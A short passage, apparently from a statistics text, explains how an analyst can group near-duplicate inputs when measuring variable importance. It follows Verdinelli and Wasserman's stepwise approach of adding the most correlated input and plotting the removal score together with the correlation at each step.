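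For near copies, the analyst also has to decide which inputs to include in the group. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, adding the most closely correlated input at each step, and plotting the removal score of the growing group. A sharp rise after the first few additions suggests that those inputs share useful information, so removing only one of them has little effect. But the score also rises when a new input adds useful information of its own, so the plot should also show the correlation at each step.
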